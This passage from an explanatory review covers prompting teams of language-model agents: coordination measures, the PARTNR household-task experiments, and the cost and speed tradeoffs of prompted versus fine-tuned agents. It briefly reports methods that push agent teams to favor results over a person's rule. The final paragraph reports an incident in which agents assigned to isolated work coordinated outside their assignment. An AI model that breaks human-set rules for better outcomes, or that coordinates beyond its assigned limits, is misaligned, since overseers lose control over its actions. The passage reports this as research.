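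Even the claim about coordination depends on the measure. Another measure tests whether two agents' guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither agent's guesses do alone. By this measure, 37 percent of groups showed significant coordination with the plain prompt, 44 percent with characters and only 18 percent with the third prompt. Riedl points to a finer-grained version of the test, in which the third prompt alone showed coordination against a stricter baseline, while the other two showed it only against a simpler one. Riedl treats the discrepancy as a sensitivity of the method. The experiment also has no condition that asks agents to think about the others without giving them characters, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

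All three prompts contained an instruction that worked against the goal. A group that followed the advice about halving exactly would win only when the target was divisible by ten. Qwen3, another model Riedl tested, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning trying to reconcile halving with the group's feedback. A prompt writer may think such an instruction is harmless because it is good advice for a single agent.

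Asking agents to think about their partners can also do harm. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 PARTNR tasks with four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. The agents couldn't send messages. The researchers varied whether agents in the same room could see what their partner was doing, whether they pooled what they knew about objects, and whether the prompt asked them to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own.

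- Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort for all four models.
- Pooling knowledge about objects saved up to 25 percent of the steps but hardly changed success.
- Asking for a prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information.

When asked for a prediction, agents mentioned their partner in 55 to 100 percent of their reasoning, so they did respond to the wording. But their predictions were often poor. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time. The longer prompt may explain some of the loss, because it also had to list the partner's possible actions.

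In both experiments, a sentence about the other agents changed how the models reasoned and behaved but didn't reliably help the team, so the results disagree less than they seem to. In the experiment set in homes, Szlatincsán and colleagues got better results by giving the agents information about their partner than by telling them to think about that partner. Messages can also supply such information, and *LLawCo* (2026) had added them to PARTNR a few months earlier.

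### What prompting gains and costs

The main advantage of prompting is that it lets a team attempt a wider range of goals. The prompted agents in PARTNR attempted 1,000 household tasks in unfamiliar homes without training on any of them, while Lin and colleagues' kitchen agents needed a reward function and practice for every class of instruction. People can also change a prompted team's goal mid-task without the interference that MAVIC has to correct, because no learned value estimates link the old instruction to the new one.

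A prompted model has to read its prompt for every decision. If two agents make a hundred decisions each with prompts of 2,000 tokens, they read 400,000 tokens, not counting the growing history of the task. Slow replies also hold up human partners. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on successful runs by the prompted 70-billion model. The smaller model succeeded almost as often, 70 percent of the time against 73, and answered 8.6 times as fast. With real people, it cut the average number of steps from 4,268 to 3,443 and did 26 percent of the work instead of 16. People working alone still finished sooner. Language-model planners can also direct trained policies, which reduces the number of model calls.

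Prompting also has no equivalent of the weights that InstructRL and ICCO use to set how much an instruction counts. In a prompted team, the balance between an order and the task depends on how each model interprets the text, and two copies of the same model can interpret it differently if they receive different observations. Developers do train language models to follow instructions, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues credit this training for the models' skill at responding to requests. But the systems described here don't train the team to follow a person's rule when breaking it would bring a better result. LangMARL and STRATA even push teams to favor the better result over the rule, since they revise text according to results.

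Assigning agents separate work also does not ensure that they stay separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the independent evaluator METR in August 2026, described a July 2026 incident in which many agents meant to work in isolation coordinated outside their assignment. Where separation matters, people have to enforce it outside the prompt and check that it holds.
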